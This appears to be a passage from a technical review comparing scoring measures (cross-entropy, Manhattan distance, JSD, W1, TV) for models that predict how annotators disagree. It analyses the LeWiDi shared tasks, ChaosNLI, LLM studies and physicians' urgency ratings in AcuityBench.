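Some of the mean changes in rank are below one place, so the means must include teams that did not move. The teams whose rank differed between cross-entropy and Manhattan distance therefore shifted by about 2.7 places on average, on leaderboards with 24 to 26 entries.

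The 79% makes the reordering look larger than it was. If one team jumps from last to first among 25, all 25 ranks change and the mean change is 1.9 places, even though the other 24 teams stay in the same order. A single jump can't fully explain the reported changes, because it would give a standard deviation of about 4.5 places and the reported one is 2. But some teams' ranks must have changed only because other teams overtook them. Ties can also increase the number of changed ranks. If four teams share first place and a new score puts one of them below the other three, its rank changes from 1 to 4 although no team has overtaken another.

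The Wilcoxon test can also favour a system with worse average cross-entropy. Suppose system X beats system Y by 0.05 nats on 95 of 100 items and loses by 5 nats on the other five. X's average is worse by 0.20 nats, so the leaderboard lists it below Y. The test strongly favours X because it uses only the signed ranks of the differences. A two-sided test would therefore find a significant difference, which a reader could mistake for support for Y's higher place.

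The table is harder to interpret because Rizzi and colleagues don't say whether any dataset got a new winner. One easily could have, since the top five ArMIS teams in 2023 scored between 0.469 and 0.472. But the changes in ranking could also be mostly in the lower half, where cross-entropies ran from 0.6 to 11.6. The paper also mentions a relationship between a dataset's entropy and the effect of changing the score, but it reports only averages over the datasets.

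It also doesn't report the clipping constant used for the leaderboard or how many entries contained zeros, so readers can't tell how much of the 79% comes from the logarithm and how much from an arbitrary constant.

The choice of entries may have mattered too. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions, and the official ranking used the set with the lowest cross-entropy for each dataset. If Rizzi and colleagues rescored only those sets, they may have left out others with a better Manhattan distance. Teams had also designed their systems for cross-entropy and might have designed them differently for another measure.

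### Why the bounded scores agree

With two labels, Manhattan distance is twice TV and Euclidean distance is √2 times TV, so the rankings and the Wilcoxon tests should be identical. The 2% must therefore come from something other than the two formulas, such as rounding or predictions whose probabilities didn't sum to 1.

Like the other two measures, JSD has an upper limit, so a few confident errors can't dominate its average. Suppose, in an example based on ArMIS, that three annotators agree on 65% of items and split two to one on the rest. Two entries always assign 100% probability to one label. The first picks the majority label every time, and the second picks it on 75% of the unanimous items and 75% of the split items. A third entry predicts 50/50 for every item. Cross-entropy uses a clipping constant of 10⁻¹², and JSD is in nats.

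| Entry | Cross-entropy | JSD | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, majority label always right | 3.22 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| Certain, majority label right on 75% | 8.52 | 0.175 | 0.62 |
| 50/50 for every item | 0.69 | 0.145 | 0.77 |

Cross-entropy ranks the entry that contains no information above one that gets every majority label right, for any clipping constant below about 0.0026. JSD and Manhattan distance both reverse that order by a wide margin, and disagree with each other only about the middle entry. A model that puts all its probability on one label beats a 50/50 prediction on Manhattan distance if it picks the majority label on more than 65% of items, but on JSD it has to do so on 81%. Disagreements like this affect fewer entries, which would explain why JSD and Manhattan distance gave different ranks to 21% of teams, while cross-entropy and Manhattan distance gave different ranks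 to 79%.

Five ArMIS teams had a cross-entropy above 0.693, the score for predicting 50/50 on every item. These teams are the most likely to gain from a bounded score, if their top labels were good enough.

Rescoring real entries can show how often the order changes, which constructed examples can't, but not which order is right. The agreement among the three bounded scores isn't independent evidence for them, because two are the same measure on this data and the third penalises confident errors just as lightly. Someone who thinks a wrong 0% should be heavily penalised could accept every number in the table and still prefer the cross-entropy ranking. Choosing between the rankings requires an outside standard, such as people's judgements of which predictions are better.

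A second series of competitions, EXIST, also keeps annotators' disagreements. It covers sexism in social media, including Spanish and English memes, and its organisers score predicted distributions with ICM-Soft, a soft version of the Information Contrast Measure. ICM-Soft measures similarity instead of distance and gives more credit for matching a rare label than a common one, so the highest possible score depends on the dataset. Comparing ICM-Soft with Manhattan distance would be a harder test of whether measures agree than the comparisons above, since Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and JSD all give the same result when the two labels are swapped.

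### The 2025 datasets and scores

For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues needed to score items with more than two possible labels. They kept Manhattan distance for unordered labels and chose W1 for the two datasets with rating scales, treating the ratings as equally spaced. They also added a task in which systems predict each annotator's label.

The irony dataset has 18,778 pairs of a social media post and a reply, in nine languages. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5.02 labels per pair, from a pool of 506 crowd workers. The sarcasm dataset has about 7,000 items with four to six ratings each. The paraphrase and inference datasets are much smaller, with 500 items each and the same four annotators throughout.

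Annotators could choose more than one label on the inference items, so the organisers treated entailment, neutral and contradiction as three yes/no questions and averaged the Manhattan distances for each. In one item, two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. A model that gives neutral a probability of 1 and the other labels 0 is off by 0.5 on both "yes" and "no" for the entailment and neutral questions, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. A model that gives all three labels a probability of 0 gets the same score, even though it predicts that no annotator would choose any label.

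The formula for this score uses only the share for each label, so it doesn't support the claim by Leonardelli and colleagues that the score also reflects which labels occur together. If two of four annotators choose both entailment and neutral and the other two choose only contradiction, every label has a share of 0.5. The shares are the same if two choose both entailment and contradiction and the other two choose only neutral.

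The paraphrase data show most clearly why the organisers needed a score for ordered labels. Four annotators choose from eleven possible ratings, so at least seven ratings are empty in every reference distribution. The three highest-ranked systems overall built their distributions from predictions for individual annotators, and a distribution built from four predicted ratings would also have at least seven empty. Suppose a system predicts −2, 0, 3 and 4 for the item about aliens, which the annotators rated −3, −1, 4 and 5.

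| Prediction | Cross-entropy, clipped at 10⁻¹² | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 3 and 4 | 21.07 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Even over all eleven ratings | 2.40 | 0.64 | 1.34 |

The system finds both groups of annotators but misses each rating by one step. W1 ranks it first, but cross-entropy and TV rank it below a prediction with no information because it matches only one rating exactly.

### Results and statistical ties in 2025

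Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The simple baseline predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item, instead of putting 100% on one label as in 2023.

| Dataset | Score (highest possible) | Best result | Tied for first | Most frequent distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | W1 (5) | 0.746 | Opt-ICL, DeMeVa | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase | W1 (10) | 0.983 | twinhter, DeMeVa, Opt-ICL | 3.231 |
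| Irony | Manhattan (2) | 0.422 | Opt-ICL, PromotionGo | 0.518 |
| Inference | Manhattan, averaged over labels (2) | 0.233 | twinhter, Uncertain Mis(Takes) | 0.595 |

Leonardelli and colleagues judge the new scores intuitive and robust, but warn that W1 values aren't comparable between datasets because the upper limit of W1 depends on the dataset. In the table, the best paraphrase result (0.983) looks worse than the best sarcasm result (0.746), but the paraphrase task has a longer scale, and its result is smaller as a fraction of that scale. The paraphrase result is also 70% lower than its baseline, compared with 36% for sarcasm.

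With five annotators, even a perfect model would have an expected Manhattan distance of 0.375 on an evenly divided irony item and 0.24 on a 90/10 item. The best irony result, 0.422, may therefore leave little room for improvement, depending on how many items are contested.

The organisers again used the Wilcoxon test to decide ties, following a procedure quoted in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025). Each team is compared with the leader of its group and shares the leader's rank, until the first team that differs significantly becomes the leader of a new group. Teams with similar scores can therefore end up in different groups. On sarcasm, DeMeVa (0.792) tied with the leader, while McMaster (0.803) came third.

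Ties also affected the overall ranking, which averages each team's rank over the four datasets. Opt-ICL came first with an average of 1.5, DeMeVa second with 2.75 and twinhter third with 3. Ranking by the raw scores alone would have kept Opt-ICL first but put twinhter second, with 3, and DeMeVa third, with 3.75. Averaging ranks avoids adding W1 values to Manhattan distances, but it discards the size of the gaps between teams' scores.

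The organisers published one distribution score per dataset, so there is no equivalent of the 2023 rescoring. The closest comparison is with the task of predicting individual annotators, which used the error rate for unordered labels and the average distance from the annotator's rating for scales. Leonardelli and colleagues found the two leaderboards largely similar, with some exceptions on irony. On irony, DeMeVa came sixth for distributions but tied for second for individual labels. The baseline that always gave the most frequent label also tied for second, which suggests that the error rate barely separated the systems.

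The mismatch in the paraphrase results is more surprising. The team twinhter had an average error of 0.080 of the scale's range on individual ratings, or about 0.8 steps. W1 pairs predicted and actual ratings in the way that minimizes the average distance between them, so it can't exceed the average error from pairing each prediction with the right annotator. If twinhter had built its distributions by counting its predicted ratings, its W1 would have been at most about 0.8, better than the 0.983 that tied for first. This assumes that its entries in the two tasks came from the same model.

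That result also depends on knowing the annotators, since every annotator in the 2025 test data had appeared in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. A system that had learned the habits of the four paraphrase annotators could do well without being able to predict how four other people would rate the same questions.

Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, tested whether the choice of score affects which model is best by comparing five ways of modelling annotators under the same settings on the four datasets. The models' ranking changed substantially with the score, and no approach was consistently best even on a single score.

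### Training on the competition's score

PromotionGo entered only the irony task. The team trained a multilingual model to directly minimise the official score, Manhattan distance, which they call L1 loss (Huang, Abeynayake and Cui, 2025, *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*). Their official result was 0.428, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL's 0.422.

Huang, Abeynayake and Cui compared training objectives on a plain version of the system. L1 loss gave a Manhattan distance of 0.451, which was 0.034 lower than with cross-entropy. KL divergence did much worse than either. They suggest that KL divergence is too sensitive to mismatched distributions, but as a training objective it is equivalent to cross-entropy, so an error or a difference in the implementation is a more likely cause. This leaves some doubt about the whole comparison.

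Two other changes helped about as much as the loss function. Translating the training items into all nine languages lowered the distance from 0.451 to 0.411. Averaging five models, each trained on a fifth of the original data, lowered it to 0.417. Both changes together gave 0.392, the best result in the paper. This is lower than the winning score of 0.422, but the two aren't directly comparable. The test labels weren't public, so the team got most of its results by submitting predictions to the competition platform, and 0.392 is the best of many configurations scored that way.

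The evidence for training on the evaluation score is thin. Kurniawan and colleagues found that cross-entropy training usually did at least as well as training on the evaluation score, even when that score was used to compare the models. A model that minimises Manhattan distance also learns the median of the annotators' shares instead of the mean, so part of its gain may come from the bias in that score when each item has about five annotators. Scoring the same predictions with cross-entropy or squared distance would show how much of the gain comes from this bias, but Huang, Abeynayake and Cui used only Manhattan distance and left other scores to future work.

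## Measurements of language models against annotators

The competition entries came from systems built to predict annotators' labels. Researchers have also tested models not built for that purpose, and a few have compared those models with a second group of people. These studies usually report two or three scores for the same predictions, so readers can check which conclusions depend on the choice of score.

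### Classifiers and 100 annotators

In 2020 Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, a dataset of their inference items with 100 labels each. Two of its three parts contain 1,514 items from the older dataset SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, also an older dataset. Only three of the five original annotators had agreed on each of these items. The third part has 1,532 abductive items, in which annotators choose the event that better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. The researchers used the Jensen-Shannon distance and KL divergence to test nine classifiers trained in the ordinary way on single labels. They also had 100 new people label 200 items from each part. The table gives the results for two of the classifiers.

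| | Abductive: distance | Abductive: KL | SNLI: distance | SNLI: KL | MNLI: distance | MNLI: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even prediction | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.356 |
| DistilBERT | 0.310 | 1.035 | 0.244 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.213 | 1.390 | 0.221 | 0.494 | 0.311 | 0.870 |
| 100 new people | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

All nine classifiers are far from the annotators under both scores. Their lowest distance on any part is 0.213 and their lowest KL divergence is 0.468, several times higher than the worst results for the new group of people.

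The distances between the two groups of people are about as low as they could be. The small-error formula for JSD gives an expected distance of about 0.040 with two labels and 0.063 with three for two random groups of 100 from the same population, which is close to the measured values. But their KL divergences are two to four times the expected 0.01 and 0.02, probably because of empty categories. If one person in the reference group chose a label that nobody in the other group chose, a clipping constant of 10⁻¹² would add 0.23 to that item's score. The excess would be explained if this happened in about one item in ten.

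The ranking of the classifiers depends heavily on which score is used. Of the 36 pairs among the nine classifiers, the two scores order 16 differently on the abductive part, 16 on the SNLI part and 10 on the MNLI part. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has the lowest accuracy on all three parts, but on the SNLI part it has the best KL divergence of the nine and the worst distance. Nie and colleagues note that its predictions on abductive items tend to be spread almost evenly across the labels, which limits its KL divergence.

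They also found that many of the classifiers could barely beat an even prediction. On the MNLI part, the even prediction beats all nine classifiers under both scores, and on the SNLI part it loses to all nine under both. On the abductive part, it beats all nine on KL divergence but loses to eight of them on distance. RoBERTa-large picks the majority label on 84% of the abductive items, so its worse KL divergence there mostly reflects its confident errors.

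The same problem affects their finding that larger models are not always better. On the abductive part, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa all have a lower distance but a higher KL divergence than the base versions. For RoBERTa, the distance falls from 0.239 to 0.213 while KL divergence rises from 0.827 to 1.390. The MNLI part is the only one where all three base versions do better on both measures.

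### Label probabilities and temperature

In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two instruction-tuned language models on 341 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The models answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers converted the raw scores for the answers A, B and C into probabilities, averaged over all six orders of the options. In some set-ups, the prompt also contained explanations by four linguists who had labelled the same items, with or without their labels. The table compares the predictions with the 100 annotators' labels. For each model, the row with explanations shows the best set-up.

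| Prediction | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single label | 9.288 | 0.422 | 0.435 |
| Labels of four linguists | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Labels of five original annotators | 1.242 | 0.281 | 0.295 |
| Even prediction | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |
| Mixtral | 0.434 | 0.292 | 0.342 |
| Mixtral with explanations and labels | 0.217 | 0.208 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
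| Llama 3 70B with explanations and labels | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.245 |

On every score, Llama 3 is closer to the 100 annotators than the five original annotators or the four linguists are. For Mixtral without explanations, this holds only under KL divergence. KL divergence is a poor guide here because it also ranks the uniform prediction far ahead of both groups of people. Five people will often miss a label that 10% of the population would choose, and KL divergence penalizes each miss heavily.

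Total variation distance (TV) is fairer to the small groups of annotators, but much of their TV is sampling error. If the population's shares for an item are 60%, 30% and 10%, the labels of five random annotators have an expected TV of 0.23 from those shares. A model with a TV below 0.295 has therefore done better than a noisy estimate of human opinion. This is useful to someone who can't afford 100 annotators, but it doesn't mean that the model understands the items better than the five people did.

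Explanations with labels improve both models on all three scores, Mixtral by a large amount and Llama 3 by a small one. Which model is better depends on the score. At their best, Llama 3 is slightly ahead on KL divergence (0.212 against 0.217), and Mixtral is ahead on Jensen-Shannon distance and TV.

A follow-up study, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), found that explanations written by a language model worked about as well as the linguists' for this purpose, as long as a few human labels were used to select them.

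All these figures also depend on how Chen and colleagues turned raw scores into probabilities. They used a softmax with a temperature of 20, which flattens the probabilities. Raw scores of 20, 15 and 10 would become 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing at a temperature of 1, but 42%, 33% and 25% at a temperature of 20. They also tried dividing each raw score by the sum of the three, which gives 44%, 33% and 22% here. Division is hard to justify because adding the same number to every raw score changes the resulting probabilities, which doesn't happen with a softmax. For Llama 3 without explanations, replacing the softmax with division raised KL divergence from 0.231 to 0.259 and TV from 0.260 to 0.284. For Mixtral, it made almost no difference.

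A high temperature improves predictions for contested items and worsens them for clear ones, and the measures give these effects different weights. Suppose a model gives the three labels the same raw scores, 20, 15 and 10, on two items. Annotators split 60/30/10 on one item and 98/2/0 on the other. The table shows each measure's average over the two items.

| Temperature | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | TV |
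|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

A temperature of 5 is best under all three scores. KL divergence ranks 20 above 1 because a temperature of 20 avoids the severe penalty on the contested item, while the other two scores rank 1 above 20. The earlier experiment with temperature scaling of RoBERTa showed the same trade-off. The ChaosNLI items from MNLI are nearly all contested by design, so a temperature of 20 would probably do worse on ordinary inference data.

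A good score per item doesn't guarantee that the predictions are useful as training data. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the language models' predicted distributions, and sets of predictions at similar distances from the annotators' distributions produced models of quite different quality. Distance correlation, which tests whether the predictions and the annotators' shares vary together across the whole dataset, was a better guide to that quality. This may be because flattening every prediction by the same rule can lower the average distance without making the language model any better at distinguishing items.

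### Reasoning models and contested items

Chen and colleagues found it difficult to get distributions by asking the models directly, but Ni and colleagues got their best results from percentages the models stated, and used these to test whether reasoning helps. They paired conventional models, tuned on human feedback, with DeepSeek-R1 series models that started from the same base model and had learned to reason at length before answering. The conventional models answered either directly or after a short chain of thought. All the questions had two possible labels, so the reported distance, the absolute error in one label's share, equals TV.

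The five datasets covered hate speech, three groups of emotions, and preferences between chatbot responses. Ni and colleagues drew 1,000 random items from each dataset, as well as 200 contested items on which between a third and half of the annotators had chosen the minority label. The TV values below are averages over the five datasets and five model sizes, without examples in the prompt.

| | Random items | Contested items |
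|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, direct answer | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Conventional model, chain of thought | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Reasoning model | 0.228 | 0.246 |

Chain of thought helped conventional models on both sets. Across all 50 set-ups, including those with examples, the reasoning models beat the conventional ones in 62% on random items but only 18% on contested items. Ni and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes models worse at predicting disagreement. Their results on contested items support this, but their results on random items under TV suggest the opposite.

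The researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's responses focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model's responses took annotators' different backgrounds into account. This difference could explain both results, because annotators agree on most randomly chosen items but not on contested ones.

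The contested set has a weakness as a test, however, because a model can do well on it by being cautious about every item. A model that always predicts 50/50 has a TV of at most 0.167 there, and 0.10 on a three-to-two split, whereas every dataset average used for the right-hand column of the table is at least 0.193. Such caution may explain part of the conventional models' advantage.

A model can have a low total variation distance (TV) on contested items while having learned almost nothing about which items people disagree on. Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small model, on thousands of human preferences between chatbot responses. On the contested items, its TV was 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best language model without examples. But on random items from the same dataset, its predicted variance, q(1 − q), had a correlation of only 0.003 with the annotators' variance, compared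 with 0.230 for the best language model. On all four hate speech and emotion datasets, a small trained model had the highest correlation.

Making reasoning models think longer, by replacing the end of their reasoning with "Wait", lowered the TV in 65% of comparisons on random items, and doing it twice lowered it in 72.5%. On contested items the gains were smaller and not significant. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt helped in 80% of comparisons on random hate speech items, but in none on chatbot preferences. Larger models were closer to the annotators in 70% of comparisons on random items and 57% on contested ones, though size helped more with predicting the majority label.

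Ni and colleagues report no logarithmic score. If reasoning models tend to state more extreme percentages, their advantage on random items could reverse under KL divergence. The researchers released the models' answers, so others could check this.

### Physicians' urgency ratings

AcuityBench tests more recent models on ordered labels. Linzmayer and colleagues compared 12 models with physicians on the 217 cases where the physicians' ratings of urgency were furthest apart. A physician who found two neighbouring levels equally reasonable could choose both, and each level got half a vote. The table shows six of the models, with their accuracy on a separate set of clear cases.

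| Model | Accuracy, clear cases | JSD, nats (rank) | W1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73% | 0.245 (1) | 0.816 (1, tied) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 0.246 (2) | 0.816 (1, tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 0.252 (4) | 0.957 (12) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.266 (7) | 0.899 (8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 0.277 (10) | 0.858 (5) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56% | 0.327 (12) | 0.915 (9) |

JSD and W1 order 19 of the 66 pairs of models differently. Switching from JSD to W1 drops Gemini 2.5 Pro from fourth to last and raises GPT-5.4 from tenth to fifth. On the clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose too urgent a level 18% of the time and too low a level only 2.5% of the time. If it leans the same way on ambiguous cases, it will often place probability several levels away from the annotators' less urgent ratings, and that distance counts heavily under W1 but not at all under JSD. W1 is the more relevant score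 for a clinic, because sending someone to the emergency department instead of to a doctor within weeks is worse than being one level off.

Accuracy on clear cases is a poor guide to a model's score on either distance. Claude Opus 4.7 is the most accurate of the 12 models but ranks seventh and eighth on the two distances, while Qwen 2.5 7B ranks tenth on accuracy and near the top on both distances. Small differences in the table mean little because six models are within 0.012 of each other on JSD and each prediction comes from only five sampled answers.

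Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that no model closely matches the physicians and that the models' predictions are more concentrated than the physicians' ratings. Comparing the models with a uniform prediction, which they don't do, strengthens this conclusion. A case counts as ambiguous only if at least two physicians chose levels that don't overlap, so with five physicians no level can have more than 80% of the votes, and with fewer valid votes the limit is lower. The JSD between a uniform prediction and such a distribution is at most 0.250, which occurs when the votes split 80/20 between two levels. A uniform prediction would therefore beat at least nine of the 12 models on JSD. It would almost certainly beat all of them, because its JSD is only 0.127 when the votes split 60/20/20 among three levels.

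The result under W1 is less certain. If two physicians choose B, two choose C and one chooses D, an even prediction has a W1 of 0.40, well below any model's average. If four choose D and one chooses B, the even prediction has a W1 of 1.10, worse than any model's average.

The low JSD of Qwen 2.5 7B may therefore reflect scattered answers more than an ability to recognise ambiguous cases. Testing this would require measuring the same distances on clear cases, where scattered answers would score worse.

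The choice of cases probably also exaggerates the models' overconfidence. The researchers picked cases on which five physicians disagreed, then used the same five ratings as the reference. In some of those cases, the physicians will have been unusually divided by chance, and another five would agree more. The contested items in the study of reasoning models have the same problem. ChaosNLI avoids it by selecting SNLI and MNLI items based on the original annotators' disagreement and using new annotators' labels as the reference.

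### Pooled predictions

Combining several models improved the fit in two studies, on every score they reported. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a JSD of 0.191 and a W1 of 0.738, both lower than any single model's.

Some of this improvement is guaranteed because TV, JSD and W1 are convex, so an average of several predictions can't score worse than the average of their separate scores. For the three pooled models, those averages are 0.265 and 0.905. Pooling also gave up to 15 answers per case instead of five, which reduces sampling error. The pooled answers were still far too concentrated. More than half fell on one level in 91% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 8% for the physicians' ratings.

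*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on political speech. Trained student assistants labelled passages by whether the speaker expressed solidarity with migrants, using either four broad labels or ten detailed ones. The researchers treated the votes of three models as a distribution. For each single model, including GPT-5, they assigned a probability of 100% to the label it chose.

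| Compared with annotators | TV, ten labels | JSD, ten labels | TV, four labels | JSD, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the annotators | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Three models pooled | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
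| Pooled predictions, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

(The values for JSD must be in bits. In nats it can't exceed 0.693 times TV, which would be 0.34 for the pooled models on ten labels.)

Apart from ties, TV and JSD rank the entries in the same order in both label schemes. Kostikova and colleagues take the pool's lead as evidence that strong models reproduce human patterns of disagreement. But the comparison favours the pool, since it is the only entry that could express disagreement. With four labels, it leads GPT-5 by only 0.01 on TV and 0.03 on JSD, and GPT-5 might have overtaken the pool if the researchers had sampled GPT-5 repeatedly or asked it for percentages. Shuffled predictions score much worse, which shows that the models respond to the content of each passage, but this would also happen if the models only predicted majority labels well.

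KL divergence would be of little use for this comparison. Three votes can cover at most three of the ten labels, and a single model covers one, so the result would depend mostly on the clipping constant.

The pool comes closer to human agreement with ten labels than with four. With ten, its TV is only 9% higher than the TV between two halves of the annotators. With four, its TV is 68% higher and its JSD is 83% higher. The gap is smaller with ten labels mainly because the annotators agree so little when using them.

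Both human baselines are split-half scores, so they are also higher than a perfect model's score. The gap is large here because at most five people labelled each passage. A model that reached 0.45 on the ten labels would therefore still be well short of the best possible score. This problem is much smaller for ChaosNLI's human baseline because it compares two groups of 100 people.
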